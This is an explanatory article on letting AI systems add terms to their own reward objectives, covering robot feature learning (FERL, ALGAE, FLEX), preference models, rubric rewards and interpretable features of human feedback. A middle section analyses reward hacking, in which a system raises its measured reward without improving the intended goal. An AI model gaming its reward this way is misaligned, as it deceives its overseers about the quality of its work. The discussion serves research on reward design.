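# Should an AI be allowed to expand the vocabulary its own objective is written in?

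## What the vocabulary of an objective is, and what it means to expand it

The objective of an AI system is whatever its developers train or set it to maximise, usually a reward that a program computes from the system's behaviour. Most objectives have several parts, or terms, which together form the objective's vocabulary. A household robot's reward may combine a few measured properties of its movements, and a chatbot's may combine the items of a written checklist. Engineers traditionally chose all the terms in advance, but many systems now add their own, usually because the original terms cannot explain choices that people make.

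A robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a desk. Its designers score it only on the mug's angle and height above the desk. The shortest route passes over an open laptop, so the owner pushes the arm aside to avoid risking a spill. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* to introduce an algorithm that lets a person teach the robot the feature it is missing.

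The usual way to write such a reward is as a weighted sum of features. A feature is a function that gives a situation a number for one property:

R(path) = θ₁ × angle(path) + θ₂ × height(path)

Each feature's total is the sum of its values at every moment of the path, and its weight θ sets how much that property raises or lowers the reward. If the route over the laptop and a detour around it take equally long, with the cup level and 20 centimetres up throughout, both features have the same totals on both routes. The rewards are then equal whatever θ₁ and θ₂ are, so no choice of weights can express the owner's preference. A more complex formula would not help either, because any function gives identical outputs for identical inputs. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that the choice of features limits what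 a system can learn, whether a linear sum or a neural network combines them.

Real pushes make this worse because they rarely leave the other features unchanged. If the owner lifts the arm by five centimetres while moving it aside, height is the only one of the robot's features that changes. A standard learning rule shifts the weights in the direction in which the correction moved the features, so the robot learns to carry mugs higher, including over laptops. Keeping track of uncertainty does not solve this. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) explains that a robot that assigns probabilities to all possible weights is still working out which weights are correct, without checking whether any are.

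### Weights, terms and meanings

Changing a weight alters how much one feature counts without changing the list of features. For example, a heavier penalty on height keeps the mug lower. Adding a term lengthens the list. Once the list includes distance from the laptop, the detour and the direct route no longer get the same score.

The function behind a word can also change while the list and the weights stay the same. In the 2021 paper by Bobu and colleagues, the laptop feature measures horizontal distance, out to 0.3 metres, so it penalises a mug above the laptop at any height. A designer could give the same name to a feature that measures straight-line distance. The robot could then carry the mug half a metre above the keyboard without penalty, even though the mug might still spill on it.

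Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, draw a similar distinction between kinds of faulty reward. A misweighted reward includes the right considerations with the wrong weights. An ontological error uses a different quantity for the same concept (an ontology is the set of things and properties a person or system uses to describe the world). Their example is traffic congestion, which a city could measure as long average commutes or as low average speed. They also describe errors of scope, as when the city measures speed only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. A changed meaning is harder to notice than an added term, because the word "congestion" could stay in the documentation and a reader comparing the old list of terms with the new one would find no difference.

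### Learning the weights from choices

Designers can set weights by hand, but more often a program infers them from what people choose. The dominant model of choice for this purpose is the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Every option has a score r, and the probability that a person picks A over B depends only on the gap between the scores:

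P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Suppose the mug's owner picks the detour 95 times out of 100. With angle and height alone, the gap is 0, so the model predicts 50% and the owner's consistency would have to be luck. Adding a feature that equals 1 for a path over the laptop and 0 for the detour, with weight −3, raises the gap to 3 and the prediction to 95%, and this better prediction is the basic case for letting a vocabulary grow.

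A new term cannot fix every misfit, though. Some people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. A new feature only adds another number to each option's score, so it cannot help. Fang and colleagues explain the limit by counting free parameters. With ten options, the model has nine free parameters to fit 45 pairwise probabilities. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when the model is wrong, the fitting procedure still returns the closest preferences the model can represent. These look like any other result.

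The same formula can train a scorer that has no listed features. To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model until the answer they preferred tends to score higher. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to their actual choice. It is 0.31 if the preferred answer leads by 1 point and 1.31 if it trails by 1. The penalty depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a stand-in learned from comparisons, with no absolute scale.

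The last step of a reward model is still a weighted sum. The final layer multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a weight and adds up the results. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, starts from those weights. But the weights apply to thousands of numbers that nobody has named. For Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, the practical problem is that people cannot tell whether such a model tracks human values or accidental patterns in its data. For example, a model that favours thorough answers can give much the same scores as one that favours long answers.

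### Terms that people can read

A rubric puts the terms back into words, as a list of written criteria with weights. A language model called the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The model being trained, whose answers the rubric scores, is called the policy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common scoring formula. An answer earns a positive weight by meeting the criterion, and the absolute value of a negative weight by not meeting it. The total is then divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

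Suppose a patient asks about chest pain, and the rubric has three criteria: the answer tells the patient to call an ambulance (weight 5), asks how long the pain has lasted (3), and recommends a drug dose unprompted (−2). An answer that tells the patient to call an ambulance, but asks nothing and recommends no dose, earns 5 + 0 + 2 out of 10, or 0.7. If it also recommended a dose unprompted, it would score 0.5.

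Anyone can read these criteria, but their meaning depends partly on the judge. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) observes that a judge's verdict depends on how it interprets and applies the rubric. Two judges may disagree about whether "go to hospital at once" satisfies the ambulance criterion. If they do, an engineer who replaces one with the other changes what the terms mean without editing the rubric.

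Researchers can instead use sparse autoencoders to look for readable terms inside a model. A language model turns text into long vectors of numbers, and a single number in a vector rarely stands for anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network whose encoder turns each vector into a much longer list of features and sets all but a few to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original vector from the remaining, active features, and training reduces the error in the rebuilt version. Zhang and colleagues made the list 16 times as long as the vector and capped the number of active features at 3/64 of the vector's length. A vector of 4,096 numbers therefore has 65,536 features, with at most 192 active at a time.

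This training does not name the features. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes two ways of working out what a feature stands for: finding the inputs that activate it most, or altering the model's state along the feature's direction and observing the effect. A person or another language model then writes a label, a short description such as "calculations and programming". The label is a guess, and its fidelity is how well it predicts when the feature is active on examples the labeller did not use.

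### Complete or readable

People can read a fixed, human-written list, and it changes only when somebody edits it. It also narrows the possible rewards so much that a program can find a good one from a handful of corrections. But the list can leave out something that matters, as it did with the laptop. Bobu and colleagues consider it impossible, for real-world tasks, to specify beforehand every feature that users might care about. Writing a thorough list also takes a lot of work. A 2026 survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, mentions a medical test for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria to cover 5,000 conversations, nearly ten for each.

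An unrestricted reward model can in principle express whatever the owner cares about, provided the information is somewhere in its input. But one demonstration of a mug going around a laptop could reflect a preference for avoiding the laptop, for upright cups or for curved paths, as the 2022 paper by Bobu and colleagues points out. A network that starts from raw measurements therefore needs a lot of varied data to tell which preference is meant. Even after training, the owner has no term to read, correct or remove. Some designers compromise by splitting the reward into parts that people have named, such as honesty and safety, but *SAFER* (2025) argues that the features inside the model that drive those scores remain just as opaque.

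Readable terms that a system makes for itself lie between these options. The system can add terms when choices don't fit the existing vocabulary, and each new term comes with a description in words. The risk is that the description may not match the function it labels. Human-made lists have this problem too (as with the two versions of "distance from the laptop"), but the person who chose the word usually chose the function as well, and other people can ask what they meant. When a system supplies both, someone has to test whether they match. If such tests are easy to run and reliable, self-made terms look much better than a reward model with no terms; otherwise, the labels may mostly give false reassurance.

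### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or while making that worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces it to compression, in which a score gives the same number to very different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one. Training then drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. The two routes past the laptop are also different behaviours that get the same score.

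A fuller vocabulary sometimes leaves less to exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a measured reward hackable if it ranks some pair of behaviours in the opposite order to the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. If the reward also counts the bedroom, at weight 1, no such pair exists, even though the kitchen is still missing.

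With other values the effect reverses. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, and the reward counts only the kitchen. This reward is crude but not hackable, because the owner also prefers any plan that includes the kitchen (worth at least 3) to any plan that leaves it out (worth at most 2.5). Adding the attic at any positive weight makes the reward hackable, even though the owner values a clean attic. The reward then ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the bedroom, while the owner prefers the bedroom. A reviewer therefore has to ask both whether people care about a proposed term and what it does in combination with the existing terms, at the weight it will have.

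It is debatable how much to rely on this definition. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may also act at random, with any probabilities, then every measured reward is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. They acknowledge that their definition is conservative, because it counts a reward as hackable if a bad trade exists at all, even if training would never find it.

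### Four powers

"Letting an AI expand its vocabulary" bundles together four powers that an organisation can grant one at a time.

The power to propose a term lets its holder put forward a candidate, whether a function, a direction inside a model or a sentence for a rubric. A proposal alone doesn't change the reward, but it affects what reviewers get to consider. The power to name a term matters, even though the name doesn't affect the arithmetic, because most people have no practical way to inspect the underlying function and will approve or reject the term based on its name.

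Anyone who can set one criterion's weight can also change how much the others count, because weights are relative. In the chest-pain rubric, the ambulance criterion accounts for half of the total. Adding a fourth criterion with weight 10 reduces that share to a quarter, even though the ambulance criterion's own weight stays the same.

The power to put a term into force is the power to decide whether it enters the reward that trains or steers the system. Before the term enters the reward, a developer can compute it, log it and compare it with human judgements at little risk. When the robot of Bobu and colleagues acquires a new feature, the feature joins the vocabulary with weight zero, so at first it has no influence on behaviour.

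Real systems don't divide these powers cleanly. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and sort them into four categories. The researchers weighted the categories at 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall". The model therefore proposed and worded the terms and shared control of the weighting with the researchers, and the finished rubrics went straight into training. In a second version, a judge model received all the criteria with their categories and returned one overall score, so the judge controlled the weighting and no one could see how much any single criterion had counted.

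## Teaching a robot a feature it lacks

The mug-carrying robot is an example of how those powers are divided when a person is present at nearly every step. Its algorithm, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), has to detect that a feature is missing, learn it from a few movements of the arm and work out how much it matters. Bobu and colleagues published it in 2021 and extended it in their 2022 paper.

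Older methods came from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would make a person's behaviour a good choice. Bobu and colleagues describe several that built features while learning the reward. Ratliff and colleagues (2007) trained decision trees to distinguish an expert's paths from other paths, and Levine and colleagues (2010) joined simple properties with a logical "and". In both cases engineers still had to supply the components these features were built from. The trees also did badly when the demonstrators were not experts, and the logical rules did not suit continuous movement. Most researchers have since either written the features by hand or used deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network computes the reward directly from raw measurements. The network then has to learn from each demonstration both what matters and how to trade it off against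 everything else. With FERL, a person teaches the missing feature separately.

### Detecting that a feature is missing

The robot uses a model of its owner that extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to every path the arm could take:

P(path) ∝ e^(β × R(path))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how closely the owner's choices follow the reward R. At β = 0 every path is equally likely, and at a very high β the owner almost always picks the best one. Programmers usually fix β in advance, but in their 2020 paper Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it from the person's behaviour. They took a low value as a sign that no weighting of the existing features explains that behaviour.

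When the person pushes the arm, the estimate takes a simple form:

β ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a\*‖²)

Here ‖a‖² is the squared strength of the owner's push, and a\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. If the robot measures only the mug's angle and height, and the owner lifts the arm straight up, the gentlest equivalent is almost the same push, so the difference is close to zero and β is high. If the owner pushes the arm sideways, neither feature changes, so the gentlest equivalent is no push. All of the owner's effort is then unexplained, and β is low. FERL starts a lesson when β falls below 0.1, a threshold that Bobu and colleagues did not tune extensively.

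The test can miss a gap. Suppose the robot has a feature for distance from the centre of the desk, and the laptop happens to be in the centre. A push away from the laptop then looks like an efficient push away from the centre, and β stays high. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation that can be overcome only with much more human input. They expect it to get worse as the robot's set of possible rewards becomes more expressive. This matters for any system that keeps adding features, because each new one is another way to explain a push that was about something else.

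A low β can also be a false alarm, because it can result from human error, such as a clumsy shove, as well as from a missing feature. The published algorithm has the robot ask for a lesson in either case, and it has no branch for an owner who has nothing to teach.

### From movements to a feature

The owner teaches the robot with feature traces, which are movements of the arm from a state where the missing property is strong to a state where it is weak (a state is the position of the arm and the objects at one moment). To teach the laptop feature, the owner places the arm above the middle of the laptop and draws it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. To teach "keep the cup upright", the owner starts with the cup upside down and turns it upright. The owner doesn't have to put numbers on the states along the way. If a trace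 has to start or end at an intermediate value, the owner can rate that endpoint from 0 to 10.

The feature should be higher at any earlier state in a trace than at any later one, so each trace ranks its states. A small neural network φ maps a state to the feature's value. Training applies the Bradley–Terry formula to pairs of states, with φ in place of the score r, which gives P(s above s′), the probability that the feature is stronger in state s than in s′.

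Order alone does not put different traces on the same scale, because one could run from 1 to 0 and another from 0.6 to 0.2. The algorithm therefore also treats all the starting states as tied with one another, and likewise all the end states. The loss that training reduces has a part for each kind of pair:

L = − Σ log P(s above s′) − ½ Σ [log P(s above s′) + log P(s′ above s)]

The left-hand sum runs over the ordered pairs and the right-hand sum over the ties. The penalty for an ordered pair is the same as for a human comparison in reward model training, so it falls as the earlier state's value rises relative to the later state's. The penalty for a tie is 0.69 if the values are equal and 0.81 if they differ by 1.

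A short lesson produces a lot of training data this way. The traces in the 2021 paper averaged 39 states. A trace of that length has 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs, so ten traces give 7,410. The ten starting states form 45 ties and the ten end states another 45, which brings the total to 7,500 comparisons. (The 2022 paper lists an average of 31 states, which would make the total 4,740.) Because ties are rare, the researchers added five extra copies of each one to the data and multiplied its loss by ten.

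All 7,500 comparisons come from ten movements of a hand, so they provide less evidence than 7,500 independent comparisons would. Within a trace, the 38 comparisons between neighbouring states already imply the other 703. If the owner always moves the arm away to the left, the network gets no information about the right-hand side of the laptop, however many pairs the program extracts.

After training, the robot adds the feature to its list with weight zero and returns to the push that started the lesson. It extends that push into a full corrected path and compares the feature's total on the two paths:

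new θ = old θ − α × (total on corrected path − total on planned path)

In this formula, θ is the weight of a penalty and α controls the step size. Suppose the laptop feature, which is high near the laptop, totals 6 on the planned path and 1 on the corrected path. With α = 0.1, θ rises from 0 to 0.5, and the robot plans a new path that keeps away from the laptop.

The robot changes only one weight per push, because people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. After a lesson, it always changes the new feature's weight. It therefore attributes the whole push to the new feature, including any part that was about height. The new feature's initial weight of zero is also only a brief safeguard, because the robot uses the push that revealed the gap to change that weight as soon as training ends, without anyone approving the feature first.

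### What the experiments found

Bobu and colleagues tested six features on a robot arm with seven joints: height above the table, the angle of the cup, distance from a laptop, distance from a laptop placed where it had not been during training, distance from a person (with a wider margin in front than at the sides), and closeness to two objects or the gap between them. Someone who understood the algorithm recorded the traces. The researchers then compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 positions, many of them far from any trace. Errors were far below those of an untrained network and mostly shrank as the number of traces grew. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features, but the network learned only the rough shape of the two-object feature.

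These results depended on which inputs the researchers gave the network, a choice an owner at home would not know existed. A full description of the arm and the objects takes 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and with so little data the network often learned patterns that held in the traces only by coincidence. Cutting the list to 36 numbers helped but did not solve the problem, so the main experiments trained each feature on either positions alone or orientations alone. An automatic rule for choosing between the two was right about 85% of the time and made the feature worse when it was wrong. When the researchers gave the network only the nine numbers relevant to the two objects, it learned that feature in detail.

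The next experiments tested whether a learned feature leads to a better reward. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third: distance from the laptop, height above the table or distance from the person. One of the features it had, the cup's angle, was irrelevant in every task, which tested whether the robot could learn to ignore it. The experiments compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which had the same two features and up to ten full demonstrations. The demonstrations averaged 61 states each, so this method had more data than FERL. FERL came closer to the true reward in all three tasks and with any number of traces. Its planned paths were also better for 100 new pairs of start and end points. Deep inverse reinforcement learning did not steadily improve with more demonstrations.

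Twelve people with technical backgrounds then tried teaching the robot features. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. The researchers told them which features to teach and let them practise on a different one first. The features learned from their teaching were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. Combined with an expert's corrections, these features also produced better rewards than the comparison method learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

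That advantage held when the robot lacked only one feature. In the 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues also built whole rewards from the participants' features, up to three at a time, and found no reliable advantage over the comparison method. Errors that do little harm in one feature may add up across several. The researchers suspect the awkward mouse interface was partly to blame, which is plausible because several participants complained about it.

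The study also did not test whether owners can work out what the missing feature is, which may be the hardest part for them. Somebody who pushes a mug away from a laptop may never have thought of "horizontal distance from the laptop, out to 30 centimetres" as something to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that some concepts, such as comfort, may be too abstract to demonstrate even for people who have them clearly in mind. A trace for comfort would need to start from the most uncomfortable position possible and move steadily away from it, and it is hard to say what either the position or the route would look like. Features with sharp edges, such as a zone the arm must never enter, could also be tedious to teach by gradual movements.

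### Is the feature worth learning?

FERL beat one method that learns without separate features, but that method may have been a poor fit for so few demonstrations. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes another such method. It makes slightly distorted copies of every path a person demonstrates or corrects, and trains three neural networks to score the person's version above the copies. If the robot already has some features, the networks receive them as extra inputs.

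They compared it with FERL on a real arm, with ten simulated people as teachers. The tasks were to stay close to the table, avoid a laptop or keep a cup upright, all while moving to a goal. The measure was regret, the difference in true reward between the best possible path and the one the robot planned. When the robot had all the relevant features from the start, FERL did better on the laptop and cup tasks, and the two were level on the table task. When the robot lacked one feature or all of them, the unstructured program had lower regret than FERL on all three tasks. FERL lost despite having more data, because its ten traces per missing feature came on top of the 20 inputs that each method received. (The discussion of the results mentions learning the feature from "the first four interactions" instead, so the exact procedure is not entirely clear.)

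This objection is serious because FERL is designed for missing features, but the evidence has limits. FERL depends heavily on well-chosen traces, and Mehta and Losey say little about how their simulated people chose them. Their study with 15 real participants did not include FERL. They also scored the path the robot planned for the task it had just practised, whereas Bobu and colleagues checked the reward across the arm's whole range. A network can do well on a practised task and still have learned an odd reward for other parts of the room.

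The two sets of results suggest that a correct feature is worth having and that the weak point is learning it. Leaving the list of features alone isn't safe either, as another of Mehta and Losey's experiments shows. They simulated 500 people who cared about three features and gave the robot only two of them. The robot used a method that assumes its features are complete, and it got worse as people answered more questions because it interpreted every answer in terms of the features it had.

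Better accuracy is therefore not a dependable reason to prefer taught features to an unstructured reward. The stronger reason is that people can plot a taught feature, reduce its weight or remove it, though the value of this depends on whether they do so.

### Language models take over the teaching

Later work removes the need for traces. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ALGAE, a system that gives a language model the path the person demonstrated and the path the robot would have taken. The model also receives a description of the task and a list of the existing features, and it proposes one new feature to explain the difference between the paths. It then writes code to compute that feature, and standard inverse reinforcement learning sets the weights. If the robot's new path still differs too much from the demonstration,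 the cycle repeats.

Peng and colleagues scored the resulting paths from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). In tests on a simulated arm, with the relevant object moved to a new place, ALGAE scored 0.93 for avoiding a laptop, 0.67 for keeping a cup upright, 0.65 for staying near the table and 0.53 for keeping away from a person. Random paths scored between 0.34 and 0.38. On the last task, a language model that wrote the whole reward from the task description also scored 0.53, so the demonstrations did not improve the score.

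ALGAE also had information it would not have in a home. To decide when to stop adding features, the program compared paths using the true features, which it was meant to find. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the method works only when the language model's expectations match what the person wants. The prompts for the arm also limit features to those that code can compute from the robot's position relative to visible objects. If an owner moves the mug slowly because a baby is asleep next door, the language model will probably propose the distance to some object on the desk.

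A system that can only add features also accumulates bad ones. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which responds to typed complaints such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" In place of the β test, a language model judges whether the existing features cover the complaint, and adds one if they don't. It may then widen features, for example from laptops to all electronics, and it drops those it judges irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. In a simple grid world, FLEX and ALGAE both scored 1.00 when the robot only needed a new feature. When it needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 and ALGAE 0.69. Over five successive corrections on a simulated arm, FLEX kept its high scores while the other methods got worse as they collected spurious features.

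Twelve participants rated FLEX above ALGAE for understanding what they meant and for avoiding unintended consequences. As in the FERL study, the researchers chose the preferences, and these were always sensible, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that the approach breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Owners most need to teach the robot these preferences, because a designer could have guessed the common ones.

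Widening a feature also changes its meaning without adding to the list of features, so the owner may not notice. The complaint was about a laptop, but the robot now avoids phones too. Most people would probably be glad of that, though they didn't ask for it.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that looks for features it is unsure about, which it identifies by how widely they vary between demonstrations, on the theory that people keep a feature steady when deliberately controlling it. The robot names the uncertain features in plain language and asks for demonstrations that focus on them. This recovered the intended reward better than asking at random. The method examines features the robot already has, so it would not discover the laptop. Unlike FERL, though, it lets the person answer a question in words before the robot settles on a weight.

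### What the person controls

| | FERL | ALGAE | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a new feature | A push that gives a low β | A gap between the robot's path and a demonstration | A complaint that a language model judges the features do not cover |
| Who chooses what it measures | The person, by moving the arm | A language model | A language model, guided by the person's words |
| What the function is | A neural network | Code | Code |
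| What sets its weight | The original push | Demonstrations | Demonstrations |
| Who approves it before use | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

FERL gives the person the most say over what the robot learns, but the result is the hardest to read. Its network, with 27 position inputs, has about 6,000 adjustable numbers, and none of them means anything on its own. The code that ALGAE and FLEX produce is much easier to check, at least for a programmer, but neither method includes a step in which anyone reads it, and most owners couldn't. The person can still object to the robot's next movement, but that helps only if the mistake shows up in that movement.

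Bobu and colleagues leave open how a robot should decide whether to accept a newly learned feature. They suggest running the confidence test again with the new feature included, or showing the person a picture of the feature or of the behaviour it produces. Participants in their study saw pictures that used colour to show the feature's value at thousands of positions of the robot's hand. After the practice round, the researchers offered them another try, and all twelve declined. Seeing the final pictures tended to make them more confident that they had taught well. That confidence may have been justified, since most of the features were fairly good.

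A picture can also look right when the feature is wrong. If the owner records every trace with the laptop in the same place, the network could learn either "distance from the laptop" or "distance from this spot on the desk", and the two pictures would be identical. Rerunning the confidence test would not distinguish them either, because both features explain the original push equally well. The difference would appear only when somebody moved the laptop.

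## Finding and naming the reasons behind human choices

Moving the laptop is an easy way to find out which of two features a robot has learned. Chatbot developers rarely have an equivalent test. They usually start with a large set of people's past choices between pairs of answers. Few of those people explained their choices, and the two answers in a pair may differ in length, tone, layout, content and willingness to help all at once.

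Two recent systems are designed to identify the reasons behind people's choices and put them into words. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for consistent differences between paired answers and check which differences predict people's choices. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, have a language model suggest why somebody might choose each option, and let people correct the conclusions. Both systems produce readable terms that a developer could build into an objective.

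*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that relied on prompting alone. The method showed a language model one pair of texts at a time, along with the person's choice, and asked for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It then grouped similar principles, kept one from each group and had the model apply each one to all the pairs. Principles were dropped if they did not help to reproduce the choices or were relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. The remaining principles form a "constitution", a short list that a model can use to judge new pairs.

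On ordinary data, a model without any list already reproduces people's choices well, so such data is a weak test of whether the list helps. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the choices in one dataset. The model alone agreed with 27% of the reversed choices, and with a constitution learned from 65 pairs it agreed with 66%. They warn that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well, and that none of them shows how people reasoned. Some of their constitutions included a rule favouring verbose or redundant answers, which the annotators probably never consciously followed.

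### From differences to labelled features

Movva and colleagues analyze the answers first and use the human choices between them only later. An embedding model (a network that turns text into a vector) represents each answer as 1,536 numbers, and the program subtracts one answer's vector from the other's. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A feature is positive if the first answer has more of some property, negative if the second has more, and zero if the property does not distinguish them.

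Using 32 features is a judgement call. On Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, 24 of the 32 features were distinct and had acceptable labels. With 128 features, 72 met the same standard. Across all the datasets, 128 features did not predict choices any better than 32. The number of "reasons" in the data therefore depends partly on how finely somebody wants to divide them.

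To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature's value is very high and writes a label describing what separates the answers. It does this five times with different examples. For each label, a smaller model then picks the answer that fits the label better in each of 300 new pairs. The label's fidelity is the correlation between these choices and the feature's values, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The program keeps the best label, but drops the feature if that label's correlation could easily be due to chance.

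On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, and the mean fidelity was 0.33. Movva and colleagues call the features that passed "high-fidelity", but that overstates how well a label has to fit to pass. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and a label at that level accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its feature. When the researchers skipped the autoencoder and labelled 32 of the raw embedding numbers instead, 12.7 passed. The autoencoder clearly helps, but a pass alone is weak evidence that a label describes its feature well.

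The test also cannot show whether a label fits just as many pairs in which the feature is zero, because the feature is active in all 300 pairs tested. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the labels as starting points and reading examples from across a feature's range.

Labels can also change between training runs. The researchers trained two autoencoders on the same data with different random starting points, then matched up their features. One run had a feature labelled "questions the user's intentions and motives instead of addressing the request". The closest match in the other run was labelled "does not directly address the request, instead asking questions or expressing confusion". The two labels overlap, but penalising suspicion of users would produce a different chatbot from penalising every request for clarification.

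People's choices enter only at the last step, when the program fits a regression for each feature:

P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β × feature + γ × length difference))

The weight β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice. The regression includes a length term because people often favour longer answers, and without it any feature that tracks length would get credit for that preference. Movva and colleagues convert each weight into a change in win rate. On one dataset, the change for refusals is −31 percentage points. Because the program shuffles which answer comes first, this means that, at equal length, the answer that refuses wins about 35% of the time and its rival about 65%. Each feature has its own regression, so two overlapping features can both get credit for the same choices.

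### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues measured predictions by AUC. This is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair in which the first answer won than to a random pair in which it lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672 over five datasets, while a reward model trained on the same choices averaged 0.766. Even though the list of features fits on one page, it recovers about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

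Results vary widely around this average. The features recover 93% of the reward model's advantage on Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple regression on the full embeddings averages about 0.70, so roughly two thirds of the average shortfall is present before the autoencoder compresses them to 32 features.

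One likely cause is that the embeddings describe the answers without the prompt. On HH-RLHF, adding terms that combine prompt and answer raised the AUC of the full embeddings from 0.647 to 0.674. Some of the missing reasons are probably about whether an answer suits the question, which no list of answer properties can express.

Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features. A language model judged that 60.4% of them matched at least one of the four active features, against 33.3% for four random inactive ones. The explanations weren't used in training, so this is evidence that the features capture things people notice. But the model was instructed to ignore direction, so an annotator who wrote that they loved the discussion of AI would count as a match for "does not discuss AI". The result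 therefore shows that annotators mention the same subjects as the labels, but not whether they were for or against them.

Three outside machine learning researchers also rated 47 features that predicted choices. By their median ratings, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The researchers were rating the concept each label described, so a clear and interesting label could have scored well even if it misdescribed the feature. Movva and colleagues call the exercise a basic "sniff test", which seems right.

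### Explaining a choice and endorsing it

A feature can predict choices without having caused them. In their October preprint, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) counted the features that "affect" preference, but in the tables of the published version they counted those that "predict" it. Even if a feature did cause a choice, a developer shouldn't necessarily reward it.

Refusing is the most unpopular property in the Arena dataset, at −31 points. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values for refusing, they found that one model had usually been right to decline a toxic request, while the other had often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer, because on Arena the person who makes the request also casts the vote. The vote is therefore good evidence of what that person wanted, but almost no evidence of what a chatbot should provide.

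The researchers then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, a tiny share of a dataset whose source files hold about 240,000, and trained a new reward model. It scored 46.2% on a standard set of safety comparisons, up from 8.9% for the original model. Guessing would score 25%, so the original votes had taught the model to favour unsafe answers. Scores on other subjects, such as maths and following instructions, did not measurably change. The new model still got more than half of the safety comparisons wrong, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with it.

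The researchers used the feature to find where to look, but they had to decide for themselves that the refusals were right and the voters wrong. A system that automatically adopted the terms it discovered, weighted to best fit the votes, would have penalised refusals. The same decision matters for public rankings, because Arena's votes also determine a leaderboard. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the leaderboard with the reversed votes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50.

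Answers that emphasise sustainability lose 34 points with Community Alignment annotators, probably because the annotators object to advice nobody asked for. When someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. When a beginner asked for help building a website, the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of being online. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

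Such answers are likely in this dataset because a single model wrote four answers to each prompt, with instructions to express diverse values. If a developer copied the −34 into a reward, the chatbot might also learn to avoid sustainability when a user asks how to cut emissions from heating a house. Movva and colleagues warn about this kind of generalisation. At least one annotator did choose a restaurant recommendation because it mentioned local and sustainable ingredients.

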